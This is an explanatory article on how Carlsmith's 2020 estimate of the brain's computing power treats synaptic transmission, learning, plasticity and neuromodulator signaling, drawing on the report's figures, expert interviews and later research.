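# Learning, Glia and Other Signaling in Carlsmith's Estimate of the Brain's Computing Power

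## What the estimate counts and where the extra costs enter

Scientists and writers have estimated the computing power of the human brain since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann made an estimate in bits per second. The estimates vary enormously because they depend on which of the brain's many processes a computer would have to reproduce. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined those processes one by one for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of his central estimate comes from the electrical pulses that pass between nerve cells. He thought that a similar amount of computation would cover learning, and that the brain's other forms of signaling would add very little.

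Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy with an academic background in philosophy, published the report on 11 September 2020 after consulting more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when advanced AI would arrive because the timing affected its grants. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made well-known forecasts that relied on when available computers would match the brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was taking a less direct approach, using estimates of the brain's computation, along with other assumptions, to work out when people could feasibly train various kinds of AI system. Her investigation drew on his analysis. Coefficient Giving now warns at the top of the report's web page that some of the content may be outdated.

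Carlsmith was looking for a computing budget large enough to do what the brain does, not the smallest one possible. He compared this to planning a brick bridge with only an old steel bridge to study. Working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need fewer. He also assumes the right software, which might be very hard to create. "Doing what the brain does" means only producing the right outputs from the inputs, on tasks such as reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, regardless of whether the computer would be conscious.

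### Neurons, spikes and FLOPs

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell. This difference creates a voltage across the membrane, typically around −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise the voltage to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon.

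The tips of the axon meet other cells, usually at their dendrites, at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a tip lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and open channels in the receiving neuron, which pushes its voltage up or down. The synaptic weight is the expected size of that push.

Carlsmith's estimate counts each arrival of a spike at a synapse, which he called a "spike through synapse". He measured the computation needed in FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. He guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at a few bits. He also assumed ample memory and capacity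 for moving data, so a real machine with the right FLOP/s could still fall short if it lacked either.

### The formula and the base count

Of the four methods he tried, Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method: model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance, and add up the cost. Neurons contain a vast amount of chemistry, and he set most of it aside with one argument. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the performance of a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out or summarize the rest. That gives three terms:

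Total budget = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms (each measured in FLOP/s)

Standard neuron signaling covers transmission at chemical synapses and the processes that determine whether neurons fire. Learning covers lasting changes to synapses and neurons. The third term covers all other signaling between cells, including any not yet discovered.

The base count covers transmission at synapses. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 1e14 (a one followed by 14 zeros) and 1e15. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy and the average rate is far lower. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the cortex's energy supply to calculate that its neurons average 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

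| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes a second, and a true average of 10 would raise the high end of the estimate tenfold. The simplest possible model uses one FLOP per spike to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The figure of 100 FLOPs per spike leaves room for complications. For instance, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had allotted 40 FLOPs to the roughly 20-millisecond response that a spike sets off in the receiving cell.

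Firing decisions may need about as much computation as synaptic transmission, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A model neuron may have to check whether to fire at every timestep, the interval at which a simulation updates its variables. There can be a thousand or more timesteps a second, while a neuron spikes roughly once a second. Carlsmith multiplied the FLOP/s required by several neuron models by 1e11 neurons. A simple threshold operation every 10 milliseconds comes to 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Eugene Izhikevich's model of a spiking neuron, at 13 FLOPs per millisecond, comes to about 1e15. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the membrane, need 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond and come to about 1e17. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary and used it as his high end. His range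 for firing decisions is again 1e13 to 1e17, and his range for learning is much the same.

Carlsmith described his choices of "low" and "high" as neither principled nor fully independent, so this agreement should not be read as corroboration. He explained in an endnote that the ranges look so alike because he began with a default of 1 FLOP per spike through synapse and then noted how much a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover. The firing-decision figures have their own arithmetic, but where to stop on the scale of neuron models was also a judgment. The top of the range largely reflects how much slack seemed reasonable to him.

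Taking all four methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave a probability of less than 10% that more than 1e21 is needed. He based the second judgment more on energy than on spikes. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer running at body temperature on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 1e21 ordinary 8-bit operations a second. He did not consider that bound conclusive, since the brain need not work by ordinary operations.

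Carlsmith also gave probabilities for a narrower case, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly its biological role. He put about a 15% probability on the minimum computation needed to run such a model being below 1e13 FLOP/s, 30% on it being between 1e13 and 1e15, 30% between 1e15 and 1e17, 20% between 1e17 and 1e21, and 5% above that. This leaves about a 25% chance that the model would need more than 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of his main range.

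### What a synapse costs between spikes

The base count includes no operations for a synapse between spikes. Carlsmith called this the "sparse FLOPs assumption", and it is reasonable in the simple model. A synapse with a fixed weight adds that weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives and adds zero the rest of the time, and a computer can in principle skip the zeros. Standard implementations of artificial neural networks often compute them anyway, but Carlsmith regarded this as an engineering challenge rather than a reason to raise the estimate.

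Other researchers count differently. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 study of brain emulation, charged for every timestep whether or not anything had happened, and so has the neuroscientist Henry Markram. With timesteps of one millisecond the sum becomes:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 timesteps a second = 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second

At one FLOP per update, the lowest estimate from counting timesteps equals the highest estimate from counting spikes. Shorter timesteps or more FLOPs per update would raise it. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the research, lists counting timesteps among the considerations that could take the total beyond 1e17. The full report concedes that the choice to count spikes "is doing a lot of work".

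Which count is right depends on whether anything important changes at a synapse between spikes. Simulations can mix the two. In a large cortical simulation from 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every timestep but synapses only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith limited his own assumption to synapses whose weight stays constant between spikes. If learning continuously changes some chemical quantity at the synapse, or if current flows continuously between two cells, as it can through channels called gap junctions, the estimate may need to include extra updates a thousand times a second.

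### The question put to each extra mechanism

Some of the brain's other signals plainly affect behaviour. For each, Carlsmith asked whether modeling it would add meaningfully to an estimate that already covers standard neuron signaling and learning. A process can be indispensable to the brain and still take little computation to model.

How much an extra mechanism matters depends on which end of the range one considers. A mechanism that needed 1e15 FLOP/s would add only 1% to an estimate of 1e17 but would increase an estimate of 1e13 about a hundredfold. Carlsmith worked in powers of ten. He observed that strictly adding up synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning would give 3e13 to 3e17, but dismissed that correction as misleadingly precise. With rounding this coarse, a mechanism that needed as much compute as everything else combined would only double the total and leave the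 stated range unchanged.

Carlsmith's best guess was that none of the extra mechanisms makes a meaningful difference. He based this partly on his impression that most experts with a view do not expect these signals to do most of the brain's information-processing, though he acknowledged that many of the comments behind this impression were not public. He also relied on four tests: speed, spatial precision, number or frequency, and evidence that the mechanism matters to task performance.

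The speed test assumes that slow parts get less done per second, just as slower components make a weaker computer. This holds only if other things are equal, and slow signals could go out in huge numbers, or follow from complicated decisions and have complicated effects. "Slow" may also refer to the time a cell takes to trigger a signal, the time the signal spends travelling, or the delay before it has an effect. Carlsmith mostly looked at these three, which are separate from how long the effect lasts.

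Low spatial precision may also reduce the computation a model needs. A chemical that spreads across thousands of cells sends them all the same signal, whereas synapses could send thousands of separate ones, so a model may need only a single value for the whole group. But Carlsmith again did not think that lower precision necessarily means less computation, because an imprecise signal might still be complex and widespread.

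Carlsmith found number and frequency the most straightforward of the tests, but allowed that rare events could still require a lot of compute, since the total is the number of events multiplied by the FLOPs each one takes. An event a thousand times rarer than a spike through a synapse would have to take a thousand FLOPs to match the simplest synaptic model, which is a lot for one event but conceivable.

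The last test concerns what neuroscientists know and does not directly measure how much computation a mechanism would require. Producing an effect in a dish of brain tissue is far from showing that it occurs in a living animal and contributes to what the animal does. Carlsmith did not assume that every candidate mechanism contributes in this way, but he granted that in some cases researchers could not easily tell if one did. A mechanism can therefore do badly on this test because the tools to study it do not exist.

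The most developed objection to the speed test came from Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University who studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. According to Open Philanthropy's summary notes, *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Carlsmith asked her whether slow chemical signaling would take little computing power to model because its effects take hundreds of milliseconds. She answered that this depends on how accurate the model has to be. Fast processes in the nervous system influence slow ones, which in turn change what is available to the fast ones, across timescales from milliseconds to years.

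Marder thought the habit of separating the timescales owes a good deal to convenience. Experimenters design protocols that last two hours, two days or two weeks, and early modellers could not practically run long simulations in steps short enough to capture spikes. A modeller can still work out how the slow processes affect the fast ones, hold that effect constant and compute only the fast part. Marder accepted that this works at some level, but only while the network is stationary, and in the slower domain "it's never really stationary". She thought such models lose the smooth transition between states, as when an animal goes from a walk to a run without falling over.

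Marder put no number on these processes, and she does not think about biology in terms of a neuron's computational power. Her objection is a reason to include slow processes in a model and let them change, but it is less clear that they would add much computation. A model can update a slow variable every 100 milliseconds and let the fast processes read it at any time, which takes a hundredth of the computation of updating it every millisecond. That saving disappears if the slow variables have to be updated as often as the fastest ones, a possibility that Carlsmith listed among the ways his range could be too low. It also disappears if there are enough slow variables. A hundred at every synapse would bring the count back to 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second.

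## Learning and synaptic plasticity

The base count treats the strength of every synapse as fixed, so learning needs a budget of its own. The full report on Coefficient Giving's website lists several kinds of change:

- Short-term plasticity alters a synapse's strength for hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds.
- Long-term plasticity alters it for longer.
- Metaplasticity alters the kind of plasticity that a synapse shows.
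- Intrinsic plasticity alters a neuron's own electrical properties, such as the voltage at which it fires.
- Neurons, synapses and dendritic spines grow and disappear. Spines are tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit.

Spikes on either side of a synapse influence how it changes. So do gene expression, neuromodulators (chemicals that regulate groups of cells), and astrocytes (star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses).

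Carlsmith budgeted for every form of learning because the brain also learns new tasks. A familiar task such as tying a shoe requires little learning, and many tasks end before the slower changes take effect. He considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method. His best guess was 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, the same as for synaptic transmission. He based this on how fast the changes happen, how much computation models of learning require, how much energy learning uses and what experts told him.

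### How often synapses change

Some of the changes are very rare compared with spikes. Carlsmith cites a 2005 experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which adult mice lost and regrew 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks. If human synapses turned over at the upper rate, the sum would be:

5% × 1e14 synapses ÷ 1.2 million seconds ≈ 4 million replacements a second

About 1e14 spikes arrive at synapses every second, and each requires at least one FLOP. Replacing a dendritic spine could therefore take more than 20 million FLOPs before spine replacement needed as much compute in total as even the simplest model of synaptic transmission. New neurons are rarer still, since adults grow at most hundreds a day, or roughly one every few minutes.

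Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) that networks of neurons can rewire themselves even faster, within tens of minutes, and that these changes accompany better performance. Even if the brain replaced every synapse each half hour, which is far more than De Schutter suggested, each replacement could take 1,800 FLOPs before the total reached 1e14 FLOP/s.

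Carlsmith expected something similar for many other lasting changes. These changes often require a cell to build new receptors or ion channels, and even gene transcription that biologists call "rapid" takes minutes. But he acknowledged that a synapse that rarely changes could still need frequent computation to determine whether it should change.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described some models in which a synapse strengthens if the neurons on both sides were active and dopamine arrives within about three seconds. The synapse needs some hidden "flag" to keep a record of this joint activity until the dopamine arrives. Setting the flags might take a lot of fast computation even if they take a long time to have any effect. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the order and spacing of two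 neurons' spikes determine whether the synapse between them gets stronger or weaker, and differences of a few milliseconds matter.

A simulation can have millisecond precision without updating every millisecond. If a flag fades at a fixed rate, a computer can store the time of the last spike and calculate the flag's current value when the next signal arrives. This shortcut is harder to use when several quantities inside the synapse keep affecting one another between spikes.

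In 2014, the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla put this internal chemistry at about 1e6 "computations per second" in each neuron, a figure Carlsmith mentioned in an endnote. That is 1e17 per second across 1e11 neurons. At one FLOP per computation, this would already reach the top of Carlsmith's range for learning. But Bhalla's computations are not FLOPs, and a model might need to capture only their combined result.

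### What models of learning cost

Neuroscientists have no consensus model of how the brain learns. Carlsmith used several existing models as examples of how much computation learning might require, relying mostly on experts' comments.

| Learning model | Carlsmith's rough cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update of a synapse |
| Synapse with several interacting variables | 2 to 30 times a model with one number per synapse |
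| First-order gradient descent | About 2 times a network that does not learn |
| Second-order gradient descent | Very large |
| Node perturbation | Less than 2 times a network that does not learn |

A Hebbian rule changes a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides, sometimes combined with a reward or error signal. The figure of 3 to 5 FLOPs per update comes from Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo, who built a simulation of 6.5 million neurons that performs perception and movement tasks. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), his rule takes a couple of multiplications and then a weight update, but the total depends on how often updates happen. One update per spike through a synapse would take 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. One per millisecond, Eliasmith's usual simulation timestep,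 would take 3e17 to 5e18 FLOP/s.

A synapse with only one adjustable number has a problem with memory. If it changes easily, new memories soon overwrite old ones, and if it resists change, it barely records new ones. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, proposed a synapse with a chain of variables that work at different speeds. They compared it to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, so pouring liquid in strengthens it and taking liquid out weakens it. The liquid gradually flows through to larger beakers further along, and can flow back:

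Rate of change of a beaker's level = (inflow from the beaker before + inflow from the beaker after) ÷ area of the beaker

Each inflow equals the difference between two levels multiplied by the width of the tube, and is negative when liquid flows out. Benna and Fusi doubled the area of the beakers and halved the width of the tubes at each step, so each beaker responds about four times more slowly than the one before it. The deeper beakers keep a trace of older levels and pull the first beaker's level back towards those older levels. The strength of a memory therefore falls in proportion to one over the square root of time, much more slowly than in earlier models.

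A short chain can cover a human lifetime. With *m* variables, its longest timescale is about 2^(2*m*+1) stored memories. Twelve variables reach about 34 million memories, or 64 years at one new memory a minute, a rate Benna and Fusi used for illustration. At one a second, 15 variables would cover a similar lifetime. Updating each variable takes about five arithmetic operations, so the whole chain takes 60 to 75 FLOPs, within the 100 that Carlsmith allowed per spike. A computer could also update the slower variables less often. If it updated each one a quarter as often as the one before, the whole chain would take a third more computation than the first variable alone.

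There is some evidence that the extra variables are useful. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, trained neural networks alternately on two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. After training on the fruit game, ordinary networks relearned to balance the pole only with great difficulty or not at all. A network with 30 variables for each weight relearned it quickly every time. It also usually learned to balance the pole well when trained only on its most recent experience, which none of the ordinary networks did consistently. But in early tests on larger networks playing Atari games, networks with the extra variables had difficulty matching ordinary ones, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not yet know why.

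Carlsmith's range of 2 to 30 times comes from this experiment. The computation grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long because Kaplanis and colleagues merged every 64 updates of the chain into one. Their choice of 30 variables was also generous, since training involved about 2^25 updates, which would need only about 12 variables by Benna and Fusi's formula.

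Most modern AI systems learn by first-order gradient descent. A computer runs an input through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backward to find how to change each weight to reduce the error. Carlsmith assumed that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so learning multiplies the total by two. Machine-learning engineers usually multiply by three, because the backward pass involves two calculations of that size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the change to each weight. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, also guessed a factor of two in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), and mentioned a method with a factor of six at worst. These differences matter little in an estimate that works in powers of ten. The starting point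 matters more, since doubling the figure for the most computationally demanding neuron models would take it beyond 1e17 FLOP/s.

It is unclear whether the brain does anything like this. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, favoured a method whose computing needs grow in the same way, partly because people learn many tasks that did not exist when the brain evolved, and learn them from little data (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, 2019). Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was sceptical of proposals for how the brain could implement backpropagation, the standard way to do the backward pass. But he still expected synaptic plasticity to take only a small number of FLOPs per spike (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, 2019).

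Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, which includes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. A full table of these effects for 1e14 synapses would have 1e28 entries. Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses such a method, and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, told him it was extremely implausible. Node perturbation makes random changes to the network and keeps the ones that lead to reward. Each step takes less computation than a step of gradient descent, but learning takes longer in larger networks, and Richards thought people learn from less data than the method would require.

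### How much energy learning uses

If learning accounted for nearly all of the brain's computation, one might expect it to use a large share of the brain's energy. Carlsmith checked this against Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the source of his low estimate of firing rates. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* attributes 28% of the neocortex's energy use to maintaining neurons' resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows caused by spikes and 13% to spiking itself. This leaves less than half for learning and everything else. "Very naively", Carlsmith wrote, adding learning would therefore less than double the computation needed for standard signaling.

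Carlsmith seems to have counted the same 13% of energy use twice. Lennie gives 13% as the total for everything associated with spikes, and nearly all of it goes to reversing the ion flows. Standard signaling then accounts for 41% of energy use, not 54%. Another 10% maintains the resting voltage of glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. If learning used all of the remaining 49%, adding it would slightly more than double the energy attributed to standard signaling. This is very unlikely, because that 49% also has to cover transport inside cells and general upkeep. A later energy budget, cited in *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity*, leaves even less energy for learning. In that budget, 75% of neurons' energy goes to synaptic transmission, spikes and resting voltage, and 25% goes to housekeeping.

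Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, made a direct estimate by adding up the energy that molecules in rat synapses use for plasticity. The total was 4% to 11% of the energy used for fast excitatory transmission. The largest item by far was phosphorylation, in which enzymes attach phosphate groups to proteins to activate them. Karbowski had almost no data on how fast this happens in active synapses except for one enzyme, CaMKII, and applied a mid-range value from it to the other proteins. If every protein were as active as possible, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission.

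Experiments on whole animals suggest that learning can use a lot of energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes one in which fruit flies were trained to form long-term memories and then deprived of food. They died about 20% sooner than untrained flies. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (2023) notes that the energy might go to synapses, to the activity of whole networks or to other changes in the animal, so these experiments do not show that Karbowski's estimate is too low.

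The step from energy to computation is weaker. Carlsmith warned that a process using very little energy can take a lot of FLOPs to model, and Karbowski's figures provide an example. At the low end, each synapse goes through about 5,000 cycles of phosphorylation a second, using about 4% as much energy as fast transmission. At one FLOP per cycle, modeling 1e14 such synapses would take 5e17 FLOP/s. A model could avoid this computation if it needed only the average state of the proteins. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought such averaging might work for molecules that settle quickly into equilibrium but not across a whole neuron, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019).

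### What the experts would allow

Several experts gave figures that fit within Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. Richards told Open Philanthropy that a basic budget of about one FLOP per spike, and ten times that for learning, seemed reasonable, although the true number could be higher or lower. Marblestone expected both dopamine-based rules and methods like backpropagation to need no more than 10 to 100 times the basic budget. Sarpeshkar allowed at least 10 FLOPs per spike for learning. Pearlmutter thought 100 FLOPs per spike with a factor of two for learning sounded fairly reasonable, but considered 100 pessimistic if it meant full-precision arithmetic.

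Carlsmith thought that 1 to 10 FLOPs would cover short-term plasticity, Hebbian rules and a doubling of the lower estimates for synaptic transmission. His upper figure of 100 covers the 30-variable synapse with some margin. In an online discussion of Carlsmith's report, one commenter called it solid overall but objected that the high end of 100 FLOPs rests mostly on one outlying expert and is otherwise padding. The objection is largely fair for synaptic transmission, where the outlying expert is Sarpeshkar. The high end for learning rests instead on one experiment, which used more variables than it needed.

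Other experts were open to much larger numbers. Kording thought learning takes about as much computation as processing, which would put it near the bottom of the range. But he also suspected that the brain adjusts ion channels as well as synapses, because whatever signal guides a synapse's improvement could also guide the channels without extra resources. Neurons have considerably more channels than synapses. In his high-end scenario, each neuron is equivalent to a small network trained by backpropagation, and the brain performs 1e20 multiplications a second.

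Kording acknowledged that neuroscientists are very bad at measuring changes in ion channels. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, a 2024 review, lists changes in the density and distribution of channels among the mechanisms that alter dendrites. This is some evidence for Kording's premise that channels change, but it doesn't support the idea that the brain optimises each channel separately.

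Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, had not heard a convincing argument for any limit on how much information a neuron can store. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019), he mentioned research into whether cells store some information in DNA, and thought molecular storage would change the estimates by several orders of magnitude. But a large store of information that a neuron seldom reads or changes would require few FLOP/s, though it would require a lot of memory, which Carlsmith assumed to be available.

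Richards also acknowledged that the molecular machinery on the receiving side of a synapse could in principle require many orders of magnitude more computation. Experiments show that disturbing these molecules alters plasticity, but he did not think this was much evidence about whether they compute anything. Their main function might be to keep a single synaptic weight stable, which is hard for a biological system.

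Learning is also the main reason for one of the higher estimates since the report. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, argued on X for about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. He imagined roughly ten variables in each compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second in ways that simple equations would not capture. With 1e14 synapses, this comes to 1e17 FLOP/s. He said his estimate would be much lower without learning and memory. He also argued that chemistry too slow to affect what the brain does at a given moment can still matter for learning. Carlsmith had interviewed him, so his view may not be entirely independent of the views behind the report.

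Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that thousands of FLOPs per spike through a synapse would be "very strange". A synapse has a limited number of mechanisms that could compute anything, and each is somewhat random. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Dalrymple's figure of 1,000 FLOPs a second per synapse comes to 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike. But the figure seems less strange when expressed as ten operations every ten milliseconds, one for each variable. Most of the total comes from updating the synapse during the long gaps between spikes, so the disagreement is partly about whether to count FLOPs per spike or per timestep.

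### How many variables and rules a synapse needs

Dalrymple cited no measurement for his ten variables, and models of laboratory experiments have used fewer. According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021), modelling work from 2015 suggests that a synapse needs at least three variables to reproduce the experimental findings, and another model uses four. These are minimums for particular experiments, and a synapse might need more to preserve memories for years.

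*A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, a 2025 simulation paper, shows how complicated the underlying chemistry is. The reactions that start a change in synaptic strength involve only ten to a few hundred signaling proteins in each spine. They happen at random and depend on where the proteins are, so ordinary differential equations describe them poorly. Simulating the chemistry therefore takes a lot of computation, but reproducing its effect on memory may not. When Benna and Fusi made the variables in their synapse model jump at random between a few dozen levels, the simulated synapses still retained memories for a long time, and the slowest variable needed only two levels.

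Plasticity also differs between parts of a neuron. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) tracked inhibitory synapses, which make neurons less likely to fire, in mice for two weeks. When the mice learned to fear a signal, the synapses on their dendrites reorganised, while those at the start of the axon became more stable. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found that fear learning strengthened responses to sound in the outermost dendrites of some neurons but not in the dendrites near the cell body. A model may therefore need several learning rules. This would not necessarily require more computation, since each synapse would only have to follow the rule for its own location.

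Learning would require more computation if the same synapse had to follow several rules at once. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a 2023 review, describes a form of plasticity in the hippocampus that works very differently from plasticity based on spike timing. A single long electrical event in a dendrite can strengthen synapses that were active within seconds before or after it. A synapse that followed both rules would need one record of its activity over milliseconds and another over seconds. If the second record simply faded with time, it would take a few extra FLOPs per spike. But if a computer had to update it every ten milliseconds, it would take at least 1e16 FLOP/s across 1e14 synapses.

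## Neuromodulators and glial cells

Neuromodulators help determine which synapses change, so the learning budget may already cover part of what they do. Like some glial cells, they also alter how neurons respond from moment to moment. In the full report on Coefficient Giving's website, Carlsmith named neuromodulation and glia as prominent candidates for signals that could make his range too low.

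### How neuromodulators work

Neuromodulators include small molecules such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, and larger ones called neuropeptides, such as oxytocin. According to *Diversity of peptide signalling in the brain* (Ludwig 2018), the brain uses more than 100 peptides as signals. Neurons also make gases such as nitric oxide, and fatty molecules called endocannabinoids, which pass straight through cell membranes.

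A neuron packs its neuropeptides into containers called dense-core vesicles, which motor proteins carry along its branches. When the neuron spikes, calcium enters and can make a vesicle fuse with the outer membrane and release its contents. Neuropeptide release takes longer and more repetitive stimulation than the release of an ordinary neurotransmitter, according to *Pool size estimations for dense‐core vesicles in mammalian CNS neurons* by Persoon, Moro and colleagues (2018). The neuron can release neuropeptides from its dendrites and cell body as well as its axon, so the layout of the synapses does not determine where they go. It has no known way to take neuropeptides back up, and it cannot reuse the vesicles.

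The neuropeptide then diffuses through the fluid between cells. Stephen Smith and colleagues wrote in 2019 that neuropeptides probably last for minutes in this fluid and reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away, roughly 10,000 times the width of a synaptic gap. Nearly all neuropeptides act on metabotropic receptors, which set off chemical reactions inside the receiving cell, whereas the receptors at fast synapses open a channel directly. Metabotropic effects start more slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

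These reactions can change how readily a neuron fires and how strongly its synapses affect it. Marder wrote in 2012 that neuromodulators "reconfigure neuronal circuits, often massively altering their output", so the same neurons with the same wiring can behave differently. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone said that different neuromodulators can put the crab stomach circuit that Marder studies into many different states, but that its fast activity within any one state is fairly easy to understand. The notes continue, "Perhaps the whole brain is like that." If so, a neuromodulator mostly changes the settings of a neuron model, and the computer does the same arithmetic with different numbers.

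### How much computation chemical signals need

Some of the best data on how often neurons release peptides come from the oxytocin and vasopressin neurons of the hypothalamus, which send hormones into the blood. Leng and Ludwig (2008), in *Neurotransmitters and peptides*, calculated that a single release site in these neurons needs several hundred spikes, on average, to release one vesicle. Carlsmith cites their more specific figures of about 400 spikes per vesicle at a nerve terminal and one oxytocin vesicle per cell every few seconds. Leng and Ludwig thought peptides were unlikely to act at precise times or places because their release is so rare.

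Suppose that every neuron in the brain released peptides at the oxytocin rate, taking "every few seconds" as every three:

1e11 neurons ÷ 3 seconds ≈ 3e10 releases a second

Each release could then take about 3,000 FLOPs before the total reached 1e14 FLOP/s, the computation required by the simplest synaptic model at 1e14 spikes a second. Even with a total of 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, each release could take 300 FLOPs.

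Including every neuron is plausible. *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*, a review of how neurons combine chemical messengers, concludes that most neurons release a mixture of them. But the oxytocin rate is probably too high for many neurons. Persoon and colleagues found 1,400 to 18,000 dense-core vesicles in each cultured mouse neuron, and stimulation released only 1% to 6% of them. At one release every three seconds, a neuron would use up its stock in between 70 minutes and 15 hours unless it made more. Under the more demanding assumption that every synapse in the brain releases one vesicle per 400 spikes, each release would have to take 400 FLOPs for peptides to need as much computation as the simplest synaptic model.

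These sums cover only sending the signal. One release can affect many cells, and a model must also compute its effects on them. Zador thought this part would take little compute too. He considered neuromodulation the brain's dominant form of global signaling, but a global signal takes fewer bits to specify, "almost by definition", according to Open Philanthropy's notes. Each neuron still has to respond to the shared signal, but adjusting one setting in each of 1e11 neurons ten times a second takes only 1e12 FLOP/s.

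Marblestone was less sure. He found it hard to rule out that slow processes such as neuropeptide signaling need a lot of computation, given how many there are, how many states they can take and how complex their interactions are. He mentioned Smith's finding of genetic evidence for dozens of distinct neuropeptide networks that directly connect all the neurons in the cortex.

The table gives a rough calculation of what it would take for Marblestone's worry to matter, assuming 100 peptides, ten updates a second and one FLOP per update.

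| What the model updates | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Each peptide's level in each of a million brain regions | 1e9 |
| Each peptide's level at each neuron | 1e14 |
| The interaction of every pair of peptides at each neuron | 5e15 |
| Each peptide's level at each synapse | 1e17 to 1e18 |

No neuron is likely to respond to all 100 peptides, so the last three rows are probably too high. Most of the reduction comes from many cells sharing one value rather than from slow updates, so Zador's argument depends heavily on how far the chemicals spread.

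Recent measurements show less spreading than Carlsmith assumed. In *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission*, Zheng, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave neurons in slices of mouse and rat brain a sensor that glows when it binds a particular neuromodulator, then stimulated the tissue electrically. The serotonin and oxytocin signals fell to about a third of their peak within 0.7 to 0.8 micrometres of the release site. Glutamate, an ordinary fast neurotransmitter, spread almost as far (0.57 micrometres). Dopamine, noradrenaline and the neuropeptide orexin gave similar results.

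Zheng and colleagues do not deny that neuromodulators also diffuse slowly over longer distances. Their earlier work found that a neuron's firing pattern affects whether serotonin stays near the release site or spreads beyond it. They also warn that their microscope may have made the spread look smaller than it was, because light from different depths in the slice can overlap. Concentrations too low for the sensor to detect might still affect very sensitive receptors farther away.

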